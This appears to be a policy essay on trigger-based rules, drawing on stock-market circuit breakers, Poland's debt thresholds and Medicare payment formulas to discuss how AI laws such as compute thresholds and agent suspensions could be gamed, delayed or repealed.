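The exchanges took several attempts to arrive at these numbers. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6 percent. A presidential task force argued that markets should plan their halts in advance, because otherwise they would get "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The first rules, in 1988, stopped trading for one hour after a fall of 250 points and two hours after a fall of 400, which were then 12 and 19 percent of the index. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage of the index. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but by October 350 points was only 4.5 percent.

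The breaker fired for the first time on October 27, 1997. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed half an hour later, but the Dow then fell so fast that the market closed for the day at 3:30. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds and set them much higher, at declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent. These were too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow fell by about 9 percent and recovered within minutes. The present thresholds, which the SEC approved in 2012, are a compromise between those two sets.

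Some shares had briefly traded for a penny during the flash crash, so regulators also wanted a response for single companies. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* dates the first version to June 2010, a month after the crash. The version that replaced it blocks any trade too far from the share's price over the previous five minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the limit is 5 percent for large companies and 10 percent for most others, and trading in the share pauses for five minutes if a larger move seems genuine. This response is much narrower than a market-wide halt because trading in every other share continues.

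### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker did not fire again until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it stopped trading four times in ten days. The table gives the falls in the S&P 500 from the previous close.

| Date | Start of the halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
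| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On March 16, trading halted one second after the market opened, before most of the 500 companies' shares had traded on their main exchange.

The index fell further after every halt, but this does not mean the halts failed. They are meant to give traders time to take in the news and find buyers, and prices may still need to fall afterwards. The MWCB Working Group found that second-to-second swings in quoted prices subsided quickly after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and swings that extreme usually subside anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile right after trading reopened, although trading volume rose and buyers returned to the shares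 that had fallen most.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were necessary. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he says there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, so the market would probably have been fine without them. There is no way to test this. The halts seem to have done little damage, unlike China's.

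### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5 percent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day (Bank of Finland research institute, BOFIT, 2016). On January 4, the first trading day, the index fell by 5 percent. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent in seven minutes. On January 7, the market closed about half an hour after opening, including the 15-minute halt.

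The regulator suspended the breaker close to midnight. Its spokesman said the breaker's negative effect had outweighed the positive one, as Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported. The Shanghai index rose almost 2 percent the next day, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*

Traders had another reason to sell that week. After the 2015 crash, China had banned large shareholders from selling for six months, and the ban was due to expire on January 8. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) cites analysts who expected these shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares. The expected sales could explain why prices fell, but they explain less well why prices fell fastest just after a halt, when a further drop of 2 percentage points would close the market for the day.

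### The magnet effect

Many economists think a circuit breaker can pull prices towards its own threshold, a phenomenon they call the *magnet effect*. Subrahmanyam (1994) gave an early argument for it in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Suppose a fund plans to sell shares at 2 p.m. but fears a circuit breaker will close the market at noon. It sells at 11 a.m. instead, when there may be fewer buyers. If many funds do the same, their sales push the price down and help cause the closure they feared.

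*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows that this can happen even in a market that otherwise works perfectly. Its model has two groups of investors who disagree about what a share is worth. For example, the optimists might value it at 100 and the pessimists at 90, with the optimists owning 90 percent of the wealth. In normal trading, the price is an average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth, or about 99.

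Now suppose the market is about to close. Many optimists have borrowed money to buy shares, and they can repay it safely only if they can sell when prices fall. They cannot sell once the market closes, so they have to reduce their holdings beforehand. The only possible buyers are the pessimists, who will pay only 90, so the price drops by 9 although nobody has learned anything new about the company. Investors who foresee the drop sell earlier, which brings the threshold closer. If the two groups were equally wealthy, the price would start at about 95 and drop by only 5, so the effect is strongest when pessimists are few.

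With a threshold of 5 percent, the model produces fewer days with price moves above 6.5 percent, but more days with moves of 4.5 to 6.5 percent. The model also implies that a breaker will fire more often than historical data would suggest, because traders behave differently once it exists.

The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds a test on trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the index approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased and further falls became more likely. But markets are more volatile on days of steep falls whether or not there is a breaker. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, consider the lack of a comparison without the breaker one of the field's main problems. Of the 33 studies they tabulate, 21 find a magnet effect and 12 do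 not. Most of the studies concern limits on single shares or futures, and two studies of China's 2016 breaker reached opposite conclusions.

The evidence from March 2020 points against a magnet effect. The index fell by 6.1 percent on March 11 without reaching the 7 percent threshold for a halt, and by 12.2 percent on March 16 without reaching the next threshold, 13 percent. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 short interruptions on two European markets, and Sifat and Mohamad count it among the studies that found no effect.

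These results may be compatible. Being unable to sell for a few minutes does a trader little harm, but being unable to sell until the next day can ruin a trader who has borrowed. If this explains the difference, the strength of the pull depends on the response, which the drafter chooses.

### Steps, length and ending

The mild first step of a graduated response can backfire if the threshold for a much harsher step is close, because people may take the first step as a signal to rush to act before the second. The table compares three sets of thresholds.

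| Breaker | First step | Next step | Trading time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, October 1997 | 4.5%: 30 minutes | About 7%: rest of the day | 24 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | 5%: 15 minutes | 7%: rest of the day | 7 minutes on January 4 |
| US, March 2020 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | Next step not reached |

After the 1997 closure, many in the industry suspected that the narrow gap between the two halt thresholds and the threat of a day-long closure had added to the selling. China built both features into its own breaker 18 years later. If the US had used China's spacing in March 2020, closing for the day at a 9 percent fall, the market would have closed early on March 12, 16 and 18, even if traders had behaved the same way. On March 18, traders would have missed a recovery that cut the day's loss from 9.8 percent to 5.2 percent.

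Distance also depends on how much the measurement moves in normal times. Chen told Vereckey that China's market needed wider thresholds because it is naturally more volatile than the American one. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* instead suggests basing halts on volatility rather than the price level, because volatility-based halts have a weaker pull in its model.

The length of a pause should depend on what people need to do during it. US exchanges shortened the halts from an hour to 30 minutes, and later to 15, partly because better technology let them match a backlog of orders faster. A pause that is too short ends before anyone has learned anything, but people have more to fear from a longer one.

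A drafter must also decide whether the response ends automatically or continues until someone votes to end it. A fixed end date reverses the default again, so that inaction ends the response. If a suspension ends after 90 days unless Congress votes to extend it, 41 senators can let it lapse, even if nobody has fixed the fault. An automatic ending makes the law easier to accept and reduces the incentive to rush, but it suits a market panic better than a lasting defect. A drafter could combine the two by letting the agency renew the suspension for a fixed period, up to a maximum, each time it finds that the developer has not passed a test of the repair.

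Brief trading halts have held up well politically. South Korea's circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index falls by 8 percent, and again at 15 percent, and closes the market at 20 percent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) reported that it had halted the main market 11 times by June 26, 2026, including five times that year. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted the July 29 halt as the eighth that year. The breaker was still in force on October 15, when it stopped trading on both the main market and the smaller Kosdaq, according to Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026).

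A 20-minute halt ends before its opponents can organise, and repealing the rule afterwards brings them little immediate relief. The Gramm-Rudman cuts of 1987, by contrast, were due to last all year, and Congress replaced them after two months. Sifat and Mohamad found no exchange outside China that had deliberately abandoned a circuit breaker, and in China the response had stopped trading for most of two days. But much of the trading industry wants circuit breakers, and six large firms helped the US exchanges to defend theirs. This record is therefore weaker evidence that a brief pause would survive if the industry opposed it from the start.

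### What would carry over to an AI pause

A market halt stops every trader on an exchange at once, so no trader gains an advantage over another. A national AI law would bind only the companies within its jurisdiction, so their foreign competitors could keep working, and anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep running it. A company could therefore lose customers or its lead during even a short pause, and traders have no such reason to resist a halt.

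The measurement would be much slower too. The S&P 500 has a new value every second, while the regulator in the invented AI law needs up to ten days to decide whether an agent caused an outage. During those days the agents can do more damage, and their developers can prepare for the suspension.

How easily a pause can be reversed depends on what it stops. A developer can save a partly trained model and continue later, so the main losses from a pause in training are time, the use of its chips and any ground that rivals gain. Suspending a deployed agent also affects people outside the company. A hospital that has built its admissions around the agent may have to bring back staff and paper forms, and it may not want to switch again when the suspension ends. But pausing training does not stop an agent that is already causing outages, so it cannot simply replace suspending the agent, even though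 it is easier to reverse.

An AI law could also have a magnet effect. The invented law gives companies three days to switch off their agents. Customers who know that the agents will stop on Thursday have good reason to give them as much work as possible before then, even though an agent of the same class has just disabled a hospital. The law should therefore stop the riskiest functions, such as running commands on other organisations' computers, as soon as the regulator publishes its finding. It could keep the three days for services that need time to switch over safely.

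A developer has more time to rush if it can see the condition coming, such as a dangerous capability it expects in its next model. If the law would block new releases but leave existing products alone, the developer might release the model early, with less testing. It might also sign up hospitals and banks to make a later suspension more disruptive, or start its largest training run before a freeze on new ones. Less testing and wider use would make a serious incident more likely, much as early selling brings a market closer to its threshold. The drafter can remove part of the incentive by applying the response to existing models and training runs as well. She could also make the exact timing unpredictable, for instance with unannounced tests. Sifat and Mohamad report that Subrahmanyam's later papers recommend discretion or randomness for market halts, but discretion would again let an official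 choose to do nothing.

Developers might instead hold back, as traders seem to have done in March 2020. This probably depends on whether one company's accident can suspend another's agents. Under the invented law, one company's outage suspends every company's agents of that class. A careful company bears the cost of its own caution and may still be shut down because of a careless rival, so it might as well earn what it can before then. If the law suspended only the agents of the responsible company and of any others that shared the fault, companies would gain more from being careful. But a suspended company would then lose customers to its rivals, which would give it a much stronger reason to contest the finding.

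An initial suspension of 72 hours could cover the entire class of agents while investigators collect logs and look for a shared fault. The 90-day suspension would then apply only to agents that had the fault or whose developers could not rule it out. Three days is a long time for a hospital to go without its agents, though it gives investigators little time to work. Nobody has yet tried such a pause, so the right length is unknown.

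## How triggers are gamed

A company that expects a suspension can rush to finish its work first, or it can try to keep the condition from being met. If it avoids the condition by making its agents safer, the law has worked. A company games the trigger when it changes whether the law takes effect without changing the danger. Governments do this too, as when Congress moved a payday by one day to meet a deficit target.

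People can manipulate four things. The examples in the last column come from the invented AI law and its 24-hour threshold for outages.

| What people manipulate | What happens | How to spot it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The measurement | The number changes but the world does not | Compare it with a similar figure that no law depends on | The developer's contract counts a half-working system as "available" |
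| The activity | People switch to something just outside the definition | Look for cases piling up just short of the line while the harm continues | An employee approves thousands of agent actions with one click |
| The timing | People act just before or after the measuring date | Look for a change that reverses soon afterwards | Engineers restore the system for ten minutes in the 23rd hour, which restarts the clock |
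| The looking | Nobody runs the test that could give an unwelcome answer | List the records a careful company would have, and ask why any are missing | The developer stops logging which agent ran which command |

Failure to look for the trigger condition is the hardest form of gaming to prove, because a test nobody ran leaves no result. It is a particular risk with AI because developers often test their own models.

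### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording of *Goodhart's law* is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A trigger is open to gaming when someone who would suffer from the response can change the measure more easily than the harm. No single company can do much about the national unemployment rate, so companies are unlikely to game it. A hospital outage is itself the harm, so it is harder to game, though the table shows that some gaming is still possible. The amount of computation used to train a model is much easier to game, because the developer chooses it and it is only a rough sign of danger.

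The incentive to game a trigger also grows with the severity of the response. A developer might not bother to evade a duty to file a report, but might work hard to avoid a 90-day suspension. A drafter who makes the response harsher should therefore expect the trigger condition to become less reliable.

### Poland's debt thresholds

Poland's constitution bars the government from taking on loans or guarantees that would push public debt above 60 percent of GDP. *The Public Finance Sector Debt Management Strategy in the years 2014-2017* (2013), from the Polish Ministry of Finance, sets out the steps that an ordinary statute requires before debt reaches that limit. Debt at the end of one year restricts the budget two years later.

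| Public debt, share of GDP | Main restrictions on the later budget |
| --- | --- |
| Above 50% | The deficit may not grow relative to revenue |
| Above 55% | No deficit, or one small enough for the Treasury's debt to fall relative to GDP; a public-sector pay freeze; higher VAT |
| 60% or more | Most of the same measures, plus balanced local budgets and a ban on new public guarantees |

At the end of 2012, Poland's debt was 52.7 percent of GDP, so the lowest step should have restricted the 2014 budget. Poland openly overrode the rule by suspending that step for 2013. The ministry objected that the step bound only the central budget and forced the government to tighten when the economy was weak. The 55 percent step stayed in force, and the ministry expected debt to reach 54.8 percent by the end of the year.

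Then the government changed the pension system. Since 1999, workers had paid part of their pension contributions into private funds. In early 2014 the government made these funds hand over about half of their assets, mostly government bonds worth around 9 percent of GDP, to the state pension system. It cancelled the Treasury bonds and credited the workers with future state pensions instead. Public debt includes bonds but not promised pensions, so the ministry forecast that debt would drop to 47.1 percent of GDP by the end of 2014.

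In *Republic of Poland Selected Issues*, a set of studies by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, Christiansen, Ebeke and colleagues (2014) concluded that the change averted the mandatory cuts at 55 percent but left public finances no better off once promised pensions were also counted. By 2060, pension payments would have used up 82 percent of the state's initial gain from the transfer.

In the government's defense, when workers began paying into private funds in 1999, the state lost contributions that it needed for current pensions and had to borrow instead. Christiansen and colleagues found that public debt had risen by almost exactly as much as the funds had accumulated. The 1999 reform had therefore turned promised pensions into measured debt, and the 2014 change reversed part of this. Poland also replaced the 50 percent threshold with new ones at 43 and 48 percent, which removed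 much of the room to borrow that it had gained. But it kept the 55 and 60 percent thresholds, so the harshest measures were nearly 8 points further away.

It is easy to check whether Poland has manipulated its measure of public debt, because the European Union has its own definition, which Poland cannot change alone. Both measures express debt at the end of the year as a share of GDP.

| Year | Polish definition | EU definition | Gap in points |
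| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 52.7% | 55.6% | 2.9 |
| 2019 | 43.6% | 46.0% | 2.4 |
| 2020 (forecast) | 50.4% | 61.9% | 11.5 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 57.1% | 70.6% | 13.5 |

In 2012 most of the gap came from a road-building fund at a state bank, whose debt only the EU definition includes. The gap's jump in 2020, which the Polish government forecast when it prepared the 2021 budget, came from pandemic spending. Brussels Signal's *Poland embarks on a path of rising debt and record deficits* (2026) attributes the jump to new funds outside the budget, run by the same bank and by the state development fund. Every government borrowed heavily in 2020, and a separate fund may simply have been the fastest way to spend. Whatever the motive, the borrowing did not bring Poland closer to the thresholds.

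Debt under the EU definition was lower than the 2020 forecast, but it passed 60 percent for the first time in early 2026, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland's public debt passes EU's 60% of GDP limit for first time* (2026). Debt under the Polish definition is now approaching 55 percent again. The statutory test uses a slightly lower version of this figure. Rzeczpospolita's *Finanse Polski pod presją. Próg 55 proc. PKB jest niebezpiecznie blisko* (2026) forecasts that version at 55.9 percent in 2027 if the government runs the full deficits its budgets allow, and at 54.8 percent on the finance minister's more optimistic assumptions.

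According to the Polish government's debt strategy, the debt ratio may cross the 55 percent threshold in 2028, which would bring the restrictions into force in 2030 (Bankier.pl's *Próg 55 proc. długu coraz bliżej* (2026)). The finance minister expects the ratio to peak at 59.2 percent in 2029, just below the constitutional limit (Teraz.sk's *Domaňski* (2026)). Economists told Rzeczpospolita that changing the threshold or the definition of debt would be the easiest way to avoid the restrictions, but also one of the worst. Investors would see that Poland owed as much as before. The president could also veto such a change, so the statute may already restrain the government a little.

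### What a compute threshold counts

Several AI laws apply to a model only if its developer used more than a set number of calculations to train it. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, or ten trillion trillion. A compute threshold is attractive because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Outsiders can also check the estimate to some extent, since large training runs need many scarce chips.

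But a developer can often reach the same capability with less of the computation that counts toward the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes ways this could happen under the AI Act, a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and a vetoed California bill.

One way to avoid a compute threshold is to split the training. Most developers train a model on a huge body of general data (pretraining) and then train it further on a smaller, selected set (fine-tuning). Suppose the legal threshold is 10^26 calculations. A developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25, then adds another 4 × 10^25 and calls this fine-tuning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, but each stage is under it. Two companies could get the same result by each running one stage. The AI Act largely closes this gap by adding up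 all computation meant to improve the model before release. The US order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by building on an existing model. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which can cut the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten. Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding untrained parts, which saves 20 to 76 percent of the computation needed to train the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a distilled model that falls below the threshold. A regulator would notice only if it checked unreleased models.

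Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer on each request. It might write a thousand answers and pick the best, for example. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training computation. A model trained with 10^24 calculations could perform like one trained with 10^26, and none of the three legal texts counts the extra computation. Running the model this way makes every answer more expensive, which would deter a company with millions of users but would be less of an obstacle to someone who needed only one good answer, such as a working cyberattack.

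These estimates are rough, because many come from small, older models and the experiments behind them were not designed to measure savings. Pistillo and Villalobos do not name any developer that has used these techniques to avoid a law. Developers use them to save money, whether or not a law applies, so a capable model just below the threshold is weak evidence of gaming. Whether the developer meant to avoid the law makes little difference to the public, because the law does not cover the model either way.

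Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that compute thresholds could miss dangerous models even if no company exploits a loophole. Regulators could once follow a few rich companies because progress depended on ever larger pretraining runs. If progress comes from other sources, such as longer reasoning, more companies can reach dangerous capabilities, and the size of a training run becomes a less reliable measure of what a model can do. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, but Caputo expects it to rely mainly on the compute threshold because its AI office cannot examine every model.

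Caputo was writing when the returns from larger pretraining runs seemed to be shrinking. Pretraining has kept improving since then, but his argument requires only that a good part of the progress comes from elsewhere. The best reply is from Institute for Law & AI staff in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), who point out that if two models spend the same computation on each request, the one with more training still tends to do better. Training computation is therefore still useful as a first filter, but it works poorly as the only condition.

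### How a fixed line loses its reach

A compute threshold can fail even if nobody games it, because training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability at first takes 10^26 calculations to train, exactly the legal threshold, and the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose also that ten new models a year exceed the threshold. Small models outnumber large ones, as is common with expensive projects, so assume that each time the amount needed falls by two-thirds, twice as many new models a year reach it.

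| Year | Calculations needed | Models with the capability | Models above the line | Share covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 × 10^25 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.4 × 10^25 | 80 | 10 | 13% |

Larger training budgets would not make the law more effective. If every developer doubled its computation, more models would cross the threshold, but the number with the capability would grow in the same proportion, so the law would still cover the same share of them. A regulator who saw the number of covered models rise each year could easily think that the law was working better.

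A fixed threshold can also become too broad over time and cover models that are harmless compared with newer ones, much as the stock exchanges' old point thresholds came to be triggered by smaller and smaller percentage falls.

### Remedies and their costs

Adding a second indicator is the obvious protection against a manipulated measurement. Either indicator should be enough to trigger the response, because if both must agree, a company has to suppress only one to block the response. But this produces more false alarms. If Poland had also applied its 55 percent step to the EU figure, it would have been triggered by the end of 2012. The government would then have had to freeze pay and raise VAT in the 2014 budget, which it drew up during an economic slowdown that the IMF (2013) had already noted.

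For AI, Weil and colleagues suggest using a computation threshold to select models and then testing what those models can do. Capability tests track danger more closely than computation does, but they are harder to define and measure. A capable model below the threshold would also go untested unless the regulator could choose to test it.

An anti-avoidance clause extends a law to activity that falls just outside its definition but achieves the same result. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, explains that New York's AI safety law includes some models distilled from a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training computation, roughly the smallest increase that reliably produces a measurable improvement. Typical fine-tuning uses less than 1 percent, so it would stay exempt. In the split-training example, the second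 stage used half as much computation as the first, so it would count.

They also suggest a threshold ten times lower for models built on earlier ones. At the end of 2024 that would have covered few developers, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model with more than 10^24 calculations. But distillation is cheap, and a team of six built one of the models they cite, so a lower threshold could eventually burden very small teams. A broader clause, covering any arrangement meant to avoid the law, would be harder to evade but would leave honest developers unsure whether it applied to them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that such uncertainty would discourage innovation. They add that a sharp threshold may lead developers to stop training just below it and release a model that makes more mistakes than it would have with further training.

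Averaging a measure over time is an easy way to make it harder to game a trigger by moving the measure just before the test date. In 2013 almost a third of the Polish Treasury's debt was in foreign currencies, and the Polish Ministry of Finance calculated that a 10 percent fall in the Polish currency would have added about 1.6 percentage points to the debt ratio. A government near a threshold could therefore gain by propping up the currency in the last week of December. The statute removes most of that gain by converting foreign-currency debt at the year's average exchange rate for the 50 and 55 percent tests. The drawback is that an average also responds slowly to real changes.

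Random audits work against both timing and the failure to look, since a company cannot prepare for a date it does not know, but they need large penalties. If hiding a model saves a developer $50 million and inspectors examine one developer in ten, a fine below $500 million leaves the developer better off on average, even if every inspection finds the model. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models and training records, which are valuable secrets, and enough skill to notice a missing test. A drafter could make violations easier to prove by extending the presumption for withheld logs to required tests that a developer never ran.

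Inspectors may still not know what to look for, whereas an employee may know that managers cancelled a test or left a teacher model out of the company's records. Weil and colleagues want the law to protect employees who report a danger to the public even if the company has broken no law or internal policy. If protection depended on a breach of company policy, a company could deny it to employees by not adopting a policy. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and some will expose trade secrets, so the regulator needs a secure channel for receiving reports and staff to investigate them.

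Even with these measures, a fixed threshold will cover fewer of the models it was meant to cover as training improves, so someone has to update it. Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They recommend assigning it to a competent body that has access to data, conducts regular reviews, and follows a statement of purpose limiting how much the threshold can change. The European Commission can already amend the AI Act's threshold, and California's technology department must review that state's definition by January 1, 2027.

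But every review gives companies another chance to lobby for a higher line, or for no change. As training becomes more efficient, leaving the line where it is has the same effect as raising it. The legislature could make delay less useful to companies by having the act lower the line automatically, say to a third of its level each year, unless the updater publishes reasons for a different figure. In the example above, the law would then cover all 80 capable models in the third year instead of ten. Many of the 70 additional models would probably come from smaller developers, who would have good reason to join the large ones in asking the legislature to raise the line.

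## How triggers are suspended, postponed and repealed

Developers who ask a legislature to raise a threshold are asking for an override. They can ask before the condition is met, when it is met, or after the response has begun. The earliest overrides attract the least notice because the response has not yet burdened or benefited anyone.

### The Medicare board that never met

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health reform, created the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) to slow the growth of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Each year, Medicare's chief actuary compared the five-year average growth in spending per patient with a target. If growth exceeded the target, the board's 15 members had to propose cuts, and the health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress found equal savings elsewhere. The law also provided that if nobody had been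 appointed to the board, the secretary had to write the cuts alone.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) explains that the act also barred Congress from considering any bill that would weaken the savings, and that the Senate could waive this rule only with the votes of three-fifths of its members. But each chamber controls its own procedure, even when the procedure is written into a statute. On the opening day of the 2013, 2015 and 2017 sessions, the House declared that these rules did not apply to it.

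The condition was never met. Forecasts in 2015 and 2016 showed growth passing the target in 2017, but the 2017 calculation moved the date to 2021. No president nominated any members to the board, and no doctor lost money. But the eventual cuts would clearly have to come out of payments to doctors, insurers and other providers, because the act forbade the board to ration care, reduce benefits or charge patients more. The expected savings were small, about $60 a year per patient between 2015 and 2019.

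AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) reports almost universal opposition to the board from the medical world, and the American Medical Association's *Independent Payment Advisory Board* credits the association with helping to end it. The House voted for repeal by 307 to 111 in November 2017, and Congress passed it in a budget bill the following February. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that repeal would add $17.5 billion to Medicare spending, none of it before 2022.

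### AI rules postponed before they began

Something similar has happened to two AI laws. They were due to start on a set date instead of after an event, so they are not trigger laws in the full sense, but a later start date also gives opponents time to organise.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set rules for "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they agreed only to postpone the start to June. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that technology companies warned the law would drive business out of the state. On May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before the act was due to start, Polis signed a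 replacement, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The new law drops the "high-risk" rules and mainly requires companies to document automated decisions and tell people about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives its starting date as January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Enforcement may start even later because, according to LawFuel, a court has put it on hold until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, a request xAI need not file until the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

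The EU's AI Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026, and to systems built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the start depend on the availability of technical standards and other support tools, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. Once the Commission confirmed that they were available, companies would have had six or twelve months to comply. If the standards never came, the rules would have started on a fixed final date.

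This would have turned an ordinary law into a trigger law with a poorly chosen condition. Company experts do much of the work in the committees that write European standards, so some of the people who could delay meeting the condition worked for firms that would gain from the delay. The final date limited how much those firms could gain.

Parliament and the member governments rejected the condition and kept the final dates. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, to those built into products, according to Leaseurope. The official journal published the change on July 24, 2026, which Garrigues calls the very last minute. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was meant to give companies the standards before they had to comply. But a company that had prepared for August 2026 gained nothing by doing so, and may prepare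 more slowly for December 2027.

### Seventeen overrides of one formula

In 1997, Congress wrote a formula to control what Medicare paid doctors. If spending on their services exceeded a target, the formula reduced their fees in later years until the excess had been recovered. It cut fees only once, by 4.8 percent in 2002. *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) lists 17 laws that Congress passed between 2003 and 2014 to prevent further cuts. Some lasted a year or two and others a single month. Congress attached many of them to bills it had to pass anyway, such as the defence budget.

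The overrides made the formula harsher. At first, fees could fall by no more than 7 percent a year, so recovering the excess would have taken longer and longer. From 2006, each override instead required the next year's fees to be calculated as if the override had never happened. If the formula required a 5 percent cut every year, and Congress froze fees for four years and then did nothing, all five cuts would take effect in the fifth year and fees would fall by 23 percent. Under the real formula, fees were due to fall by 27.4 percent in January 2012.

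Congress had an accounting reason to let the cuts build up. Official cost estimates assume that current law will take effect, so a one-year freeze followed by a large cut appeared to cost only one year's money, while permanent repeal looked very expensive. In July 2012, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a ten-year freeze would cost $273 billion. By the following February, slower spending had halved that estimate, and repeal became easier to discuss. The same accounting that makes automatic unemployment benefits hard to enact therefore helped keep this formula in law, although it did not cause the cuts to be made.

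In April 2015 the Senate voted 92 to 8 to abolish Medicare's physician payment formula, days before doctors would have felt a 21.2 percent cut (Backer, 2015, *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts*). The repeal was estimated to add $141 billion to the deficit, according to Parker Poe. Forty-one senators could have blocked it, but only eight voted against it.

The formula may still have saved money. The fee increases Congress allowed between 2003 and 2014 totaled about 9 percent, while consumer prices rose by about 30 percent. Doctors who had just escaped a 20 percent cut were in a weak position to demand a raise. This is weak evidence at best, because nobody knows what Congress would have paid doctors without the formula, and doctors can also earn more by providing more services.

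An AI law could accidentally repeat this mistake if it adds up the days missed each time a legislature postpones a suspension. After several postponements, the eventual suspension may be so long that no one will enforce it. A missed response should either lapse or restart at its original length.

### Sweden softens a pension cut

Sweden adjusts its public pensions automatically. Every year, officials divide the pension system's assets, including the expected value of future contributions, by the pensions it owes. If the ratio is below one, pensions grow more slowly or shrink until the system is back in balance. In 2008 the stock market fell, the system's reserve funds lost 21 percent, and the ratio dropped below one for the first time, to 0.9672. The law required a 3.3 percent pension cut in 2010, on top of a 1.3 percent fall due to weak wages.

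Sweden would hold a general election that September. According to Weaver (2011), in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, a former finance minister proposed putting 200 billion kronor into the system to avoid the cut, and asked whether the parties behind it really wanted to face 1.6 million pensioners. Instead, the parties agreed to value the reserve funds at their average over three years, and parliament passed the change in October 2009. Sundén (2009), in *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*, gives the projected effects on pensions:

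| Year | Original rule | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | −4.6% | −3.0% |
| 2011 | −1.7% | −2.8% |
| 2012 | +0.8% | −0.5% |
| All three years | −5.5% | −6.2% |

The totals in the last row are calculated from the yearly figures. The new rule reduced the cut in the election year but was expected to leave pensioners slightly worse off by 2012. Government agencies objected that an average would also make the ratio a less accurate measure of the system's health. De Tavernier writes in a 2021 OECD chapter that the government also lowered taxes on pensions, which moved part of the cost to the general budget.

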